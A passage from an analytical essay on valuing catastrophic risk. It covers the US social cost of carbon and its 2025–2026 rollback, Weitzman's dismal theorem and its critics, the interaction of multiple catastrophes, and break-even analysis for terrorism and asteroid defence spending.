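| New climate model, growth and emissions projections, and discounting method | $44 | $59 | 1.3 |
| New damage functions | $59 | $80 | 1.4 |
| Near-term discount rate of 2% instead of 3% | $80 | $185 | 2.3 |

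The lower discount rate adds $105 here partly because it is applied last. If it were applied first and multiplied the original $44 by the same factor, it would add only $58. It still has the largest effect in either order. The evidence for the 2% rate is that real interest rates had fallen for decades, which concerns financial markets and not the climate.

### Whose damage counts

The case for counting only domestic damage is that Americans pay for American regulations, and the 2003 version of Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on effects on citizens and residents. EPA replied that the available models cannot isolate those effects. For the United States, they count damage that physically occurs inside its borders, which leaves out damage to American investments, military bases and supply chains abroad. For example, the American disk-drive maker Western Digital lost $199 million when floods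 hit Thailand in 2011.

EPA also cited reciprocity as a reason to count global damage. The United States emits about 12% of the world's greenhouse gases, so most of the climate damage Americans suffer comes from other countries' emissions. If every country counted only the harm to itself, they would all emit too much. Matthew Kotchen, an economist whose work EPA cites, calculated that the United States would gain from a worldwide carbon price equal to nearly 75% of global damage.

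This argument depends on other governments responding. EPA cites an estimate that other countries have pledged to cut between 2.4 and 10.8 tonnes for every tonne the United States has pledged to cut, but that ratio does not show that American policy caused the other pledges. A price well above $7 seems well justified, since the domestic figure omits real losses to Americans. The case for the full global price depends more on diplomacy, or on the view that harm to foreigners should count for its own sake.

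### Where the models put the catastrophe

In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), William Nordhaus, the economist who created DICE, reported interviews with 19 experts. He asked them for the chance that warming would permanently cut world income by at least a quarter. For 3°C of warming by 2090, the median answer was 0.5% and the mean was 4.8%. Natural scientists gave probabilities 20 to 30 times as high as mainstream economists did. As with the reactor experts, the result depended on whom Nordhaus asked and how he combined their answers.

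Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer used the survey in their 2000 version of the model. Because concern had grown, they doubled its probabilities to 1.2% at 2.5°C and 6.8% at 6°C. They assumed that a catastrophe would cost 30% of income, which made the expected loss at 2.5°C 0.36% of output before any adjustment for risk. They raised this to about 1% to allow for people's dislike of large risks, and total damage from all causes came to 1.5%. Roughly two-thirds of the modelled damage at that temperature therefore came from a catastrophe whose probability was based on 19 interviews. DICE spreads this loss along a smooth curve, so no run of the model contains a catastrophe.

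PAGE, which Chris Hope built for European officials, instead includes a random "discontinuity", a sudden and lasting loss of income that strikes in some runs and not in others. It becomes possible once warming passes a threshold, and each further degree makes it more likely. The table uses the central settings of two versions, the one behind the $21 figure and the one the working group adopted in 2013:

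| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 5°C | 3°C |
| Added probability per degree above it | 10 points | 20 points |
| Share of output lost | 10% | 15% |
| Expected loss at 4°C | None | 3% of output |
| Expected loss at 6°C | 1% of output | 9% of output |

The expected loss at 6°C rose ninefold between the two versions of Hope's model because he had revised his reading of the scientific literature, not because a discontinuity had occurred. FUND, the third model, had no separate term for catastrophe, so the official price averaged three different treatments of the worst case.

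Later researchers tried to model particular tipping points, such as permafrost thawing and releasing more carbon, or an ice sheet disintegrating. *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (Dietz, Rising and colleagues, 2021) combined eight of them in one model. Together, the eight tipping points raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with about a 10% chance of more than doubling it. Steve Keen and other critics thought the modelled losses were far too small. Dietz and colleagues conceded that their estimates were probably a lower bound but maintained that they were informative.

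EPA's 2023 figure does not include this work. The agency lists abrupt damage from crossing critical thresholds among the effects its modelling omits, along with most damage from extreme weather. The official price thus rose to $190 after EPA had dropped PAGE's random catastrophe. The new estimates do include unlikely but severe outcomes from uncertain warming and economic growth, but they cannot reflect a kind of damage that is missing from the equations. (The next section takes up Martin Weitzman's argument that the worst cases can make an average meaningless.)

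### Damage curves that outrun the data

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in 2013 that modellers had essentially made up their damage functions, with little theory or data behind them. The 2016 version of the DICE model, for example, sets damage at 0.236% of output times the square of the warming in °C, which gives 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. A curve that rises with the fourth power of warming could give the same damage at 3°C but 34% at 6°C. The world has warmed by only a little over 1°C, so observations cannot show which curve is right.

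Pindyck (2016) proposed asking experts how likely extreme outcomes are, such as a 20% fall in output, without asking what would cause them. He then divided the expected loss by the emissions cuts needed to avoid it. If avoiding an expected loss of $100 trillion requires cutting a trillion tonnes, the average value is $100 a tonne. His survey gave a value of more than $200 a tonne, or about $80 to $100 when he excluded outlying answers. This method makes the probability of catastrophe explicit, but it replaces the modellers' guesses with experts' guesses, and Nordhaus's survey had already shown how far experts can disagree.

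The modellers' best reply is to use better evidence. Rennert and colleagues built their damage functions from recent research on four kinds of harm. Of their $185 estimate, heat-related deaths account for $90, agriculture for $84, energy use for $9 and sea-level rise for $2. When they replaced these functions with two based on surveys of the wider literature, the total changed by between −18% and +11%.

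That agreement supports the estimates for moderate warming more strongly than those for extreme warming, because all the functions extrapolate from much the same experience. The agricultural figure is also very uncertain, ranging from a benefit of $23 a tonne to a loss of $263. The sea-level figure is small partly because the model assumes that coastal communities prepare in the best possible way.

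Robson's *#DoEDeepDive* quotes with approval a 2025 Energy Department report that describes estimates of the social cost of carbon as "if-then" statements that hold only if their assumptions do. The description is fair, but an estimate of zero depends on its assumptions just as much.

### Estimates above $1,000

Most recent research has raised the figure by adding harms that earlier models left out. Eos' *With the Ocean Included, the Social Cost of Carbon Doubles* reports a 2026 study in which including damage to fisheries, corals, mangroves and ports raised one model's estimate from $51 to $97 a tonne. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes another study, which found that heat reduces workers' output enough to add $41 a tonne. Officials cannot simply add these sums to $190, because the models use different assumptions and may count some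 of the same losses.

Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig reached a much higher figure in a 2024 working paper by changing the method. Earlier economists had mostly compared each country's warm years with its cool ones. Bilal and Känzig instead used natural swings in global temperature, which is more strongly associated with storms, droughts and heatwaves than local temperature is. They found that a 1°C rise cuts world output by about 12%, and the first version of their paper put the social cost of carbon at $1,056.

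Sceptics point out that the method has only about 60 observations since 1960, because global average temperature provides one a year. A warm year may also coincide with an oil shock or a recession. Bilal and Känzig control for some of these events, but the effects of a temporary swing caused by El Niño may still be a poor guide to those of permanent warming, to which people have time to adapt. Their result is a reason to doubt that $190 is an upper limit, but the evidence is too weak to justify replacing it with $1,056.

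*Nature* retracted one prominent high estimate in December 2025, after other researchers found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had strongly affected it. The 2024 article had projected that climate change would cut world income by 19% within about 25 years, and central banks had used its results in their climate scenarios.

### A court rejects zero

American agencies adopted a price for carbon because they lost a lawsuit. In 2006 the Department of Transportation set fuel-economy standards for light trucks and assigned no value to the carbon dioxide emissions they would prevent, arguing that published estimates varied too widely. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in November 2007 that this was arbitrary, and reissued its opinion the next year. The judges accepted that the estimates covered a range, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero".

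By leaving the harm out, the department had counted it as zero, as the NRC's safety goals do with sabotage. The court did not say what the number should be, and the department's next proposal used $7 a ton, with a range from zero to $14. In 2016 another federal appeals court upheld counting damage worldwide. Neither ruling required every agency to use a particular figure, so a later administration could use $1 and still satisfy a court's demand for a positive value.

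### The withdrawal of 2025 and the repeal of 2026

On 20 January 2025 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which disbanded the interagency working group, withdrew its estimates and told EPA to consider removing the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. That May, OMB told agencies to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions only where a statute plainly required it. In June EPA proposed repealing the carbon limits on power plants, and its analysis put no value on the climate damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*).

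EPA then removed the legal basis for the limits themselves. Its 2009 endangerment finding concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which obliged the agency to regulate them under the Clean Air Act. On 12 February 2026 the agency repealed the finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Tandon, Keating and colleagues (2026) explain in *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?* that EPA relied mainly on a legal argument. It argued that the relevant section covers pollution that causes local or regional harm, and that Congress would have needed to authorise climate regulation more clearly.

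The agency also called vehicle standards "futile", because even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would change global temperature by less than the margin of error. The social cost of carbon is meant to answer that argument by valuing each tonne avoided. According to an estimate that Tandon and colleagues cite, the Biden-era standards and related policies would have avoided nearly 8 billion tonnes of emissions over three decades. By the ratio in the worked example, that would have prevented less than 0.004°C of warming, too little to measure. Before discounting, avoiding those emissions would still be worth about $1.5 trillion at $190 a tonne, $400 billion at $51 and $8 billion at $1.

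Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing the standards for cars and light trucks will cost Americans more than $800 billion over 25 years, whereas EPA projects savings. The institute estimates that the costs of repeal for power plants exceed the benefits by about $1.5 trillion. It is not neutral on the social cost of carbon, since it led the work behind one of EPA's 2023 damage functions.

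Opponents of the repeal have filed two main challenges in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* lists 17 health and environmental groups in the first case and 24 states, with several cities and counties, in the second. Their strongest authority is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) finds the agency's attempts to get around that decision unpersuasive, although its writer once argued for EPA's reading of the Act.

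The case has moved slowly. In April the court set deadlines for preliminary motions but not for the main briefs, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). It still had not scheduled those briefs in mid-August, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both sources support the repeal and accuse the court of stalling, but some of the delay began with a motion to postpone the briefs while EPA considered a petition to reverse its decision.

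### How long an official price lasts

The social cost of carbon has changed with every change of president since 2009, whereas the NRC has kept its safety goals since 1986 and left its price for radiation dose at $2,000 for 27 years. No statute fixes the social cost of carbon, so a president can withdraw it by executive order, and each administration has a reason to do so because of the sums at stake. Better climate science would not settle the choices with the largest effects, which are the discount rate and whether to count harm to people in other countries, because they are partly ethical.

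The working group tried to make the price durable through peer-reviewed models, public comment and regular updates, which improved the estimate but did not protect it. A price set in legislation would probably last longer, because a president would need Congress to repeal it. But EPA repealed the endangerment finding even though a statute and a Supreme Court decision supported it. If the courts restore the finding, EPA will again have to regulate greenhouse gases, but it will not have to use any particular price.

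Governments outside Washington still use the figure. Canada adopted EPA's new estimates in 2023. In October 2026 Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, cited $262 a tonne in her energy plan, according to WVTF's *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (2026). That is roughly EPA's 2023 estimate for current emissions, adjusted for inflation.

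## Whether expected loss can be calculated when the worst cases dominate

An expected loss is useful only if, beyond some point, worse outcomes are too improbable to change it much. When Glennerster's team removed the cut-off from their pandemic estimates and allowed for pandemics up to human extinction, the expected yearly loss doubled. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes there is no such point, and the expected loss grows without bound. He called this result the dismal theorem. It concerns risks with little data and no known upper limit, and his main example was climate change.

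### From an uncertain spread to an infinite price

Weitzman starts with C, future consumption after climate damage, expressed as a multiple of today's consumption. Nobody knows how widely the possible values of C are spread, so in his model analysts must estimate the spread of ln C from n observations, which represent the scientific studies done so far.

If analysts knew the spread, they could use a single bell curve, which has a thin tail because extreme outcomes become rarer faster than exponentially. Because they don't know it, they have to average over bell curves of every width the data allow. The widest curves supply nearly all the extreme outcomes, so the averaged curve has a fat tail. As consumption, C, approaches zero, the height of that tail shrinks only in proportion to 1/|ln C|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, where n is the number of observations and k represents what analysts knew before they saw the data.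 More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as a bell curve's.

The last premise is that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as a person's consumption nears zero. In the utility function Weitzman uses, which is standard in economics, one more unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is current consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to someone who has lost 99% of it.

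Weitzman then asks how much consumption people would give up today for one sure unit in the future. The answer is

E[M] = β × E[C^(−η)]

where β discounts future wellbeing and E is the average over all outcomes. If ln C follows a bell curve with mean μ and known spread s, the answer is finite: β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2). With the fat-tailed curve, it is infinite. As |ln C| grows, the value of a unit rises exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. Discounting does not help, because any β above zero still gives infinity.

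The amount of data determines how bad an outcome must be before this happens. At η = 2, value times probability starts to grow once ln C falls below about −(n + k)/2. If n + k is 6, that point comes when consumption has dropped to 5% of today's level, a disaster worth worrying about. If n + k is 50, it comes when consumption has dropped to about a hundred-billionth of today's level, far less than a cent a year for the average person, so the infinity comes from outcomes with no real meaning. Weitzman thought the theorem mattered less for asteroids than for climate change, because astronomers have data on orbits and past collisions.

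### A thin tail and a fat tail

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two forecasts of warming by the end of the century. In both, the chance of 4.5°C or more is about 10%, but one has a thin tail and the other a fat one. To keep the example simple, he assumes that warming of T degrees divides consumption by 1 + T, which is much harsher than the climate damage models in the previous section. At η = 2, one more unit of consumption is then worth (1 + T)² times what it is worth today.

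| Warming of at least | Chance, thin tail | Chance, fat tail | Value of one more unit at that warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% | 30 |
| 6°C | 5.0% | 7.5% | 49 |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% | 121 |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% | 441 |

A guaranteed unit of future consumption is worth, on average, 13 units today under the thin-tailed forecast and infinitely many under the fat-tailed one. In the fat tail, each doubling of 1 + T makes the unit four times as valuable but the outcome only about 2.5 times less likely, so the average grows without limit as more extreme outcomes are included. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which forecast was right.

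### Where the fat tail comes from

Weitzman took his own numbers from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the long-run warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. On average, the studies implied about a 5% chance of more than 7°C. He then allowed for further releases of greenhouse gases from thawing soils and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, though he called these figures "wildly uncertain". They now look too high, since in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged it very likely that climate sensitivity was between 2°C and 5°C.

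The tail can stay fat even if the range narrows. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, gives a simple physical reason. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed, but melting ice and other feedbacks amplify this to 1.2/(1 − f), where f is the strength of the feedbacks. Warming is 3°C if f is 0.6, 6°C if it is 0.8 and 12°C if it is 0.9. An error of 0.1 in f therefore changes the warming estimate much more when f is high, so if uncertainty about f follows a bell curve, the distribution of warming has a fat tail.

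Nordhaus accepted the mathematics, but in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011), he found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis. Weitzman similarly wanted analysts to judge the theorem's relevance case by case.

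Millner found two weak points in the case for a fat tail. First, the fat tail depends on how Weitzman represents ignorance. Before seeing any data, his analysts give very large spreads a probability that shrinks only as a power of their size. Another standard way to represent ignorance makes large spreads exponentially unlikely, which gives the forecast a thin tail. Second, if climate sensitivity is twice as high, the planet takes about four times as long to reach its final temperature, so the warming possible by any given date may have an upper limit.

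But the expected loss can be infinite even if temperature has an upper limit. The usual damage functions rule this out by leaving people with some consumption at any temperature, even one they could not survive. If consumption instead reaches zero at a temperature that has a positive probability, the expected loss is infinite for any η of 1 or more, whether the tail is fat or thin, so the argument then depends on the utility function.

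### An infinite value for the first dollar

According to Millner, several economists objected that the theorem concerns only the first tiny transfer to the future, and that each further transfer is worth less. An infinite value for the first transfer therefore does not mean that society should give up everything.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that people in the future will have nothing and a 99% chance that they will consume as much as people do today. If today's generation can safely store some of its consumption for them, the first unit stored has infinite expected value. But with η = 2 and no discounting, the best amount to store is only about 13% of today's consumption, or about 6% if the chance of having nothing is 0.1%.

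Millner replies that nobody can store consumption safely against climate change, because cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Suppose the probability density of warming falls as 1/Tᵍ in the tail, and that damage divides consumption by an amount that grows as T^γ. The expected loss is then finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

With g = 2, as in the feedback model, and γ = 2, as in DICE, η must be below 1.5. If η is 2, which is more usual, a policy's expected benefit can be calculated only if the policy thins the tail enough to raise g above 3. This reply holds only if utility has no lower limit, a premise Pindyck rejects.

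### Capping the loss

Pindyck sees little sense in an infinite value for one more unit of consumption. Zero consumption means death, and people do not put an infinite value on avoiding death. He therefore assumes that the value of a unit stops rising at some level of warming. His formulas give these averages for a sure unit of future consumption:

| Value stops rising at | Consumption left | Thin tail | Fat tail |
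|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 6% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| Never | Approaches zero | 13 | Infinite |

With a cap at 5°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one, because it gives a higher chance of warming by 2°C or 3°C. Pindyck concludes that strong action on climate can be justified without a fat tail, since a real chance of warming above 10°C is reason enough to act if everyone agrees that it would be a catastrophe. But the table also supports Weitzman, because the answer under the fat-tailed forecast ranges from 8 to 63 depending on where the cap is set, and no observation can show where to set it.

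Weitzman had used a cap himself and expected this reply. He set a minimum level of consumption below which people die, and tied it to a parameter λ, the value of a statistical life divided by yearly consumption per person. For an ordinary death, λ is about 100. For the end of civilisation, he thought it should be much higher. At η = 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of that end is

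w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

| λ | Share given up to remove a 0.5% chance | Share given up to remove a 0.01% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 50% |

Weitzman gives the 83% figure as an example. He argued that a cap replaces infinity with a number that depends on a quantity nobody understands. Nordhaus and Pindyck published critiques in a 2011 symposium, where Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars of his model.

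Millner thought a smoother utility function could avoid an arbitrary cap. His version treats everyone as having a cushion of extra consumption that no disaster could take away, so the value of one more unit of consumption stays finite even for someone who otherwise has none. In his example, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption falls by a factor of about 100 million as the cushion grows, and is no longer very sensitive to the cushion's size once it is large. But by then the cushion is four times today's consumption. This implies that a dollar is worth only about 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to an average person today, which is hard to believe of anyone facing starvation.

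Millner also cites a theorem that if utility has a lower limit, outcomes with a probability below some very small threshold cannot change which of two policies is better. The threshold depends on how low the limit is. If the worst outcome is a million times as bad as an ordinary loss, a one-in-a-million chance of it counts as much as a certain ordinary loss.

Once the expected loss is finite, the discount rate can matter again. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) reports a test that ran a climate-economy model with fat-tailed inputs. The worst cases strongly affected the results, but under some plausible assumptions the weight given to future wellbeing did too.

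### Two catastrophes that each pass the test

Even a finite expected loss can mislead an analyst who looks at one catastrophe at a time. Pindyck imagines twelve catastrophes, each of which society would pay 10% of its income to avoid if it were the only one. Paying that much to avoid each of the twelve would take 120% of income.

In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) work through a case with two catastrophes. Each is certain to strike at a future date and halve consumption unless society averts it. Averting one costs 35% of consumption today and at the later date. With η = 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/C over the two dates, where C is consumption, so values closer to zero are better.

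| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption to avert either catastrophe, and each project costs 35%, so each passes a cost-benefit test on its own. Yet the best choice is to avert one and accept the other, because society would give up at most 60% to avert both. After giving up 40% for the first, it would have 60% left and would give up at most another 20 percentage points, a third of what it has left, for the second. The second project costs 35% of what it has left, which is slightly more than a third.

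Two effects reduce the value of the second project. Society is poorer after paying for the first, so each further sacrifice hurts more. Society also no longer faces the first catastrophe, so the second would strike people who are better off. For the same reason, society would give up more to avert one catastrophe while the other remains a threat. If the other did not exist, it would give up only 33%.

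Martin and Pindyck then extend the analysis to catastrophes that strike repeatedly and at random. They find that, measured in utility, the benefits of averting several catastrophes add up while the costs multiply. If each of many small catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption to avert and costs 1.5%, society should avert 17 of them at η = 2 and only 6 at η = 4. Ranking catastrophes one by one can also lead to the wrong choice. In one example with three catastrophes, society should avert the first if it can avert only one, but the best plan overall is to avert the other two and leave the first.

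This is a serious problem for measures that take a noticeable share of national income, such as very rapid cuts in emissions, but it matters less for cheap ones. The $15 billion a year that the G20 panel wanted for pandemics is about 0.015% of world output, so spending it would leave almost as much money for other dangers. An agency could still overstate the benefit if it assumed in its estimate that other large catastrophes would remain.

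### Multiplying the value of a life by eight billion

Both λ and the pandemic estimates rely on the value of a statistical life, a figure meant for small risks. At the $1.3 million per life that Glennerster's team used, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $10 quadrillion, or roughly a century of world output. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of that loss gives an expected loss of about 10% of a year's output. A 1 in 10 chance gives about ten times a year's output, which nobody could pay. For the same two probabilities, Weitzman's formula with λ = 100 gives 9% and 91% of output. Multiplying the probability by the loss therefore gives a tolerable estimate when the chance of extinction is small, but not when it is large.

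A harder problem is that someone who accepts extra pay for a dangerous job is pricing their own death in a world that otherwise carries on, not the loss of everyone they know or of all later generations. The NRC advisory committee's formula for large accidents raises the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so if 8 billion people died, it would count each death about 96 times. The wage data can't show whether the right weight is 1, 96 or some other number.

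Actual spending does not settle the question either. Nordhaus took the small sums spent on defence against asteroids as a sign that people would not pay much to avoid a catastrophe. Millner objects that a few officials make those decisions, and that they probably do not include the most cautious people. He shows that society's total can be infinite even if every individual's utility has a lower limit, as long as some people are extremely averse to risk. His proof assumes that risk aversion in the population has no upper limit. Every real population has such a limit, but a small cautious minority could still account for much of the total.

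Analysts must also decide how to count people who die or are never born. Méjean et al. note in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* that earlier research largely ignored this question. Suppose 8 billion people each have a wellbeing of 10, where zero is a life barely worth living. A catastrophe then kills half of them and lowers the survivors' wellbeing to 9.

| What analysts add up | Before | After half die | After everyone dies |
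|---|---|---|---|
| Average wellbeing | 10 | 9 | Undefined |
| Total wellbeing, in billions | 80 | 36 | 0 |
| Total wellbeing above 2 per person, in billions | 64 | 28 | 0 |

If analysts consider only average wellbeing, as Millner says Weitzman and his critics implicitly do, 4 billion deaths do not count as a loss in themselves. Using total wellbeing fixes this, but it also implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, happy one. Millner prefers to count only wellbeing above a set level, here 2, which avoids that conclusion and makes the loss from a catastrophe somewhat smaller. The level is an ethical choice that cannot be inferred from market prices.

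### Sunstein's case for precaution

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, proposed a way to act without settling these numbers. In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), he argued that governments should take special precautions against catastrophic harm even when it is unlikely or nobody can give it a probability. In some of those cases, he thought they should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He still wanted governments to consider the costs and choose the cheapest effective measures.

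The main objection is that precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own, a problem Sunstein himself had raised against broader versions of the precautionary principle. Weitzman asks how to compare the worst cases of climate change with those of nuclear power or of deliberately altering the climate, either of which might be part of the remedy. If both options could end in catastrophe, a government has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, which requires at least a rough estimate of their probabilities.

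## Deciding without a probability: break-even analysis and capped liability

Officials responsible for preventing terrorism don't have even a rough estimate of its frequency that they can trust. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals for that reason, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still has to decide which security rules are worth their cost. Its analysts have often calculated how likely an attack would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its cost. Congress has also acted without a probability, for both reactor accidents and terrorism, by limiting what companies and their insurers must pay and leaving the rest of the loss to be dealt with later.

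### Attackers who respond to defences

A terrorist may attack a system because its backup is weak, but a weak backup does not make a pump fail more often. Suppose a group will attack either an airport or a railway station this year. A successful attack would cost $10 billion at the airport and $6 billion at the station, and an attack on either has a 50% chance of success. The group chooses the airport, so the expected loss is $5 billion.

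The government then improves airport security and cuts the chance of success there to 20%. The group can now do more damage at the station, where the expected loss is $3 billion, so the new security saves $2 billion. Spending more on the airport alone would save nothing more. An analyst who treats attacks like equipment failures will miss the shift to the station and calculate that the expected loss has fallen to $2 billion, a saving of $3 billion.

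This also makes past attacks a poor guide. The hijackings of September 2001 succeeded partly because crews had learned from earlier ones to cooperate with hijackers. Passengers on the fourth plane heard what had happened to the others and fought back the same morning. A decade with few attacks is also hard to interpret, because the defences may have worked, the attackers may have gone elsewhere, or there may have been few attackers.

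Richard Posner, a federal judge known for applying economics to law, made a related point in an online chat quoted in Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005). A reader told him that cars were probably a greater danger than terrorists, and Posner asked how the reader could know. There is a long record of road deaths, but a count of past terrorist attacks cannot rule out a nuclear one. The post accused Posner of abandoning the cost-benefit methods that had made him famous.

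### How likely an attack would have to be

Break-even analysis avoids the need to estimate the probability. Analysts calculate how probable a disaster must be for a measure against it to be worth its cost:

required yearly probability = yearly cost of the measure / (loss × share of the risk removed)

If a measure costs $100 million a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $10 billion attack, the required probability is $100 million divided by $1 billion, or 10% a year. The measure is worth its cost if such an attack would otherwise happen at least once every ten years. The answer changes greatly with the other two inputs:

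| Loss from one attack | Measure removes 1% of the risk | Measure removes 10% | Measure removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 attacks a year | 1 a year | 1 every 5 years |
| $10 billion | 1 a year | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 50 years |
| $100 billion | 1 every 10 years | 1 every 100 years | 1 every 500 years |

OMB recommends a version of this method for benefits that agencies cannot express in dollars. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) quotes OMB's instruction to ask how small those benefits could be before a rule stopped being worthwhile. Under DHS's 2010 definition, reproduced by IADC Lexicon, decision makers compare the required probability with what they believe about the threat. In the definition's example, officials reject a policy because it would have to make an attack 100 times less likely to justify its cost.

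### Passports at the land border

One DHS rule required travellers entering the United States by land from Canada and Mexico to show a passport or similar document. RAND, a policy research institute, considered the available data and methods too weak for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so it used break-even analysis instead. Using a commercial model built for insurers, it estimated the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on the value given to deaths and injuries. The rule would have to reduce the country's terrorism risk by 7% to 13% to be worth its cost, which implies a cost of roughly $350 million a year. If the true risk were half as large, the required reduction would double to between 14% and 26%.

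The researchers had reversed the usual calculation, supplying a probability and solving for the share of risk removed. They still could not say whether document checks would remove 7% of the risk, 13% or almost none. In 2004, Congress had already ordered the government to require such documents, so the analysis could have influenced the details of the rule but not stopped it. The rule took effect at land borders in June 2009.

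The Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, also used break-even analysis when it proposed in 2008 to tighten security for large private aircraft. The Mercatus Center, a research centre often critical of regulation, called this "about as good as it can do" because the benefit of preventing terrorism was probably impossible to measure.

### When any answer sounds plausible

The method doesn't stop an agency from declaring the required probability plausible. If the break-even rate is one attack every ten years, few people can prove that the true rate is one every thirty. The agency also chooses which attack to analyse. In the example above, replacing a $10 billion attack with a $100 billion one lowers the required frequency from once a decade to once a century, without any new evidence about terrorists.

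The share of risk a regulation removes can be as uncertain as the probability of a catastrophe, and it shrinks when attackers switch targets. The National Academies point out that neither break-even analysis nor the other methods OMB recommends shows whether a regulation will produce its expected benefits.

Rules that each pass the break-even test can also fail it as a group. Suppose an attack causing $10 billion in damage happens once a decade on average, and ten measures each cost $100 million a year and remove 10% of whatever risk remains. Any one of them alone would just break even. All ten together cost $1 billion a year but remove only 65% of the risk, which prevents an average of $650 million in losses a year.

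Applying the test to a whole programme avoids that mistake. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* puts the added cost of domestic security in the decade after September 2001 at more than $1 trillion. In 2009 the increase in federal, state and local spending was $75 billion. Assuming that spending removed 45% of the risk and a typical attack cost $100 million, it would break even only if 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, would succeed without it. If each attack cost $200 billion, about the scale of September 2001, the break-even rate would be one every 14 months.

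Calculations like this are the best defence of the method, because they show readers what an official must believe to support the spending and let them disagree. An invented probability inside an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would be much harder to find. The method is better at ruling measures out than at approving them. A measure that breaks even only at four attacks a day is plainly not worth funding, but a break-even rate of one a decade doesn't settle the question, because it only could be right.

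### The probability implied by a budget

Posner used a similar calculation to judge existing budgets in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He divided a government's yearly spending against a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, and took the result as the probability the spending implied. He concluded that the government should spend more if the best estimate of the true probability is much higher than that. This is the break-even formula with the assumption that the spending removes all of the risk.

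Asteroids suit this method because astronomers can estimate how often they strike without a record of losses. They count objects whose orbits pass near the Earth and study past impacts on the Earth and Moon. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a review of Posner's book, reports that an object one or two kilometres wide strikes once every 100,000 to 1 million years, and a 10-kilometre object once every 50 million to 100 million years. Across all sizes, asteroids cause an expected 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all from the largest and rarest strikes.

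| Catastrophe | Posner's loss | Yearly spending | Implied yearly probability | Estimated yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-kilometre asteroid, everyone dies | $600 trillion | $4 million | 1 in 150 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 2-kilometre asteroid, 1.5 billion die | $3 quadrillion | $4 million | 1 in 750 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Engineered plague, 100 million Americans die | $1 quadrillion | $2 billion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, Parson's guess |

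The case for more spending is strongest for the smaller asteroid. Insurance Journal (2017) converts Posner's figures into an expected loss of $12 billion a year, 3,000 times the $4 million budget. A programme that removed only 0.1% of that risk would reduce the expected loss by $12 million a year. Astronomers have since found more than 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and none of them is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

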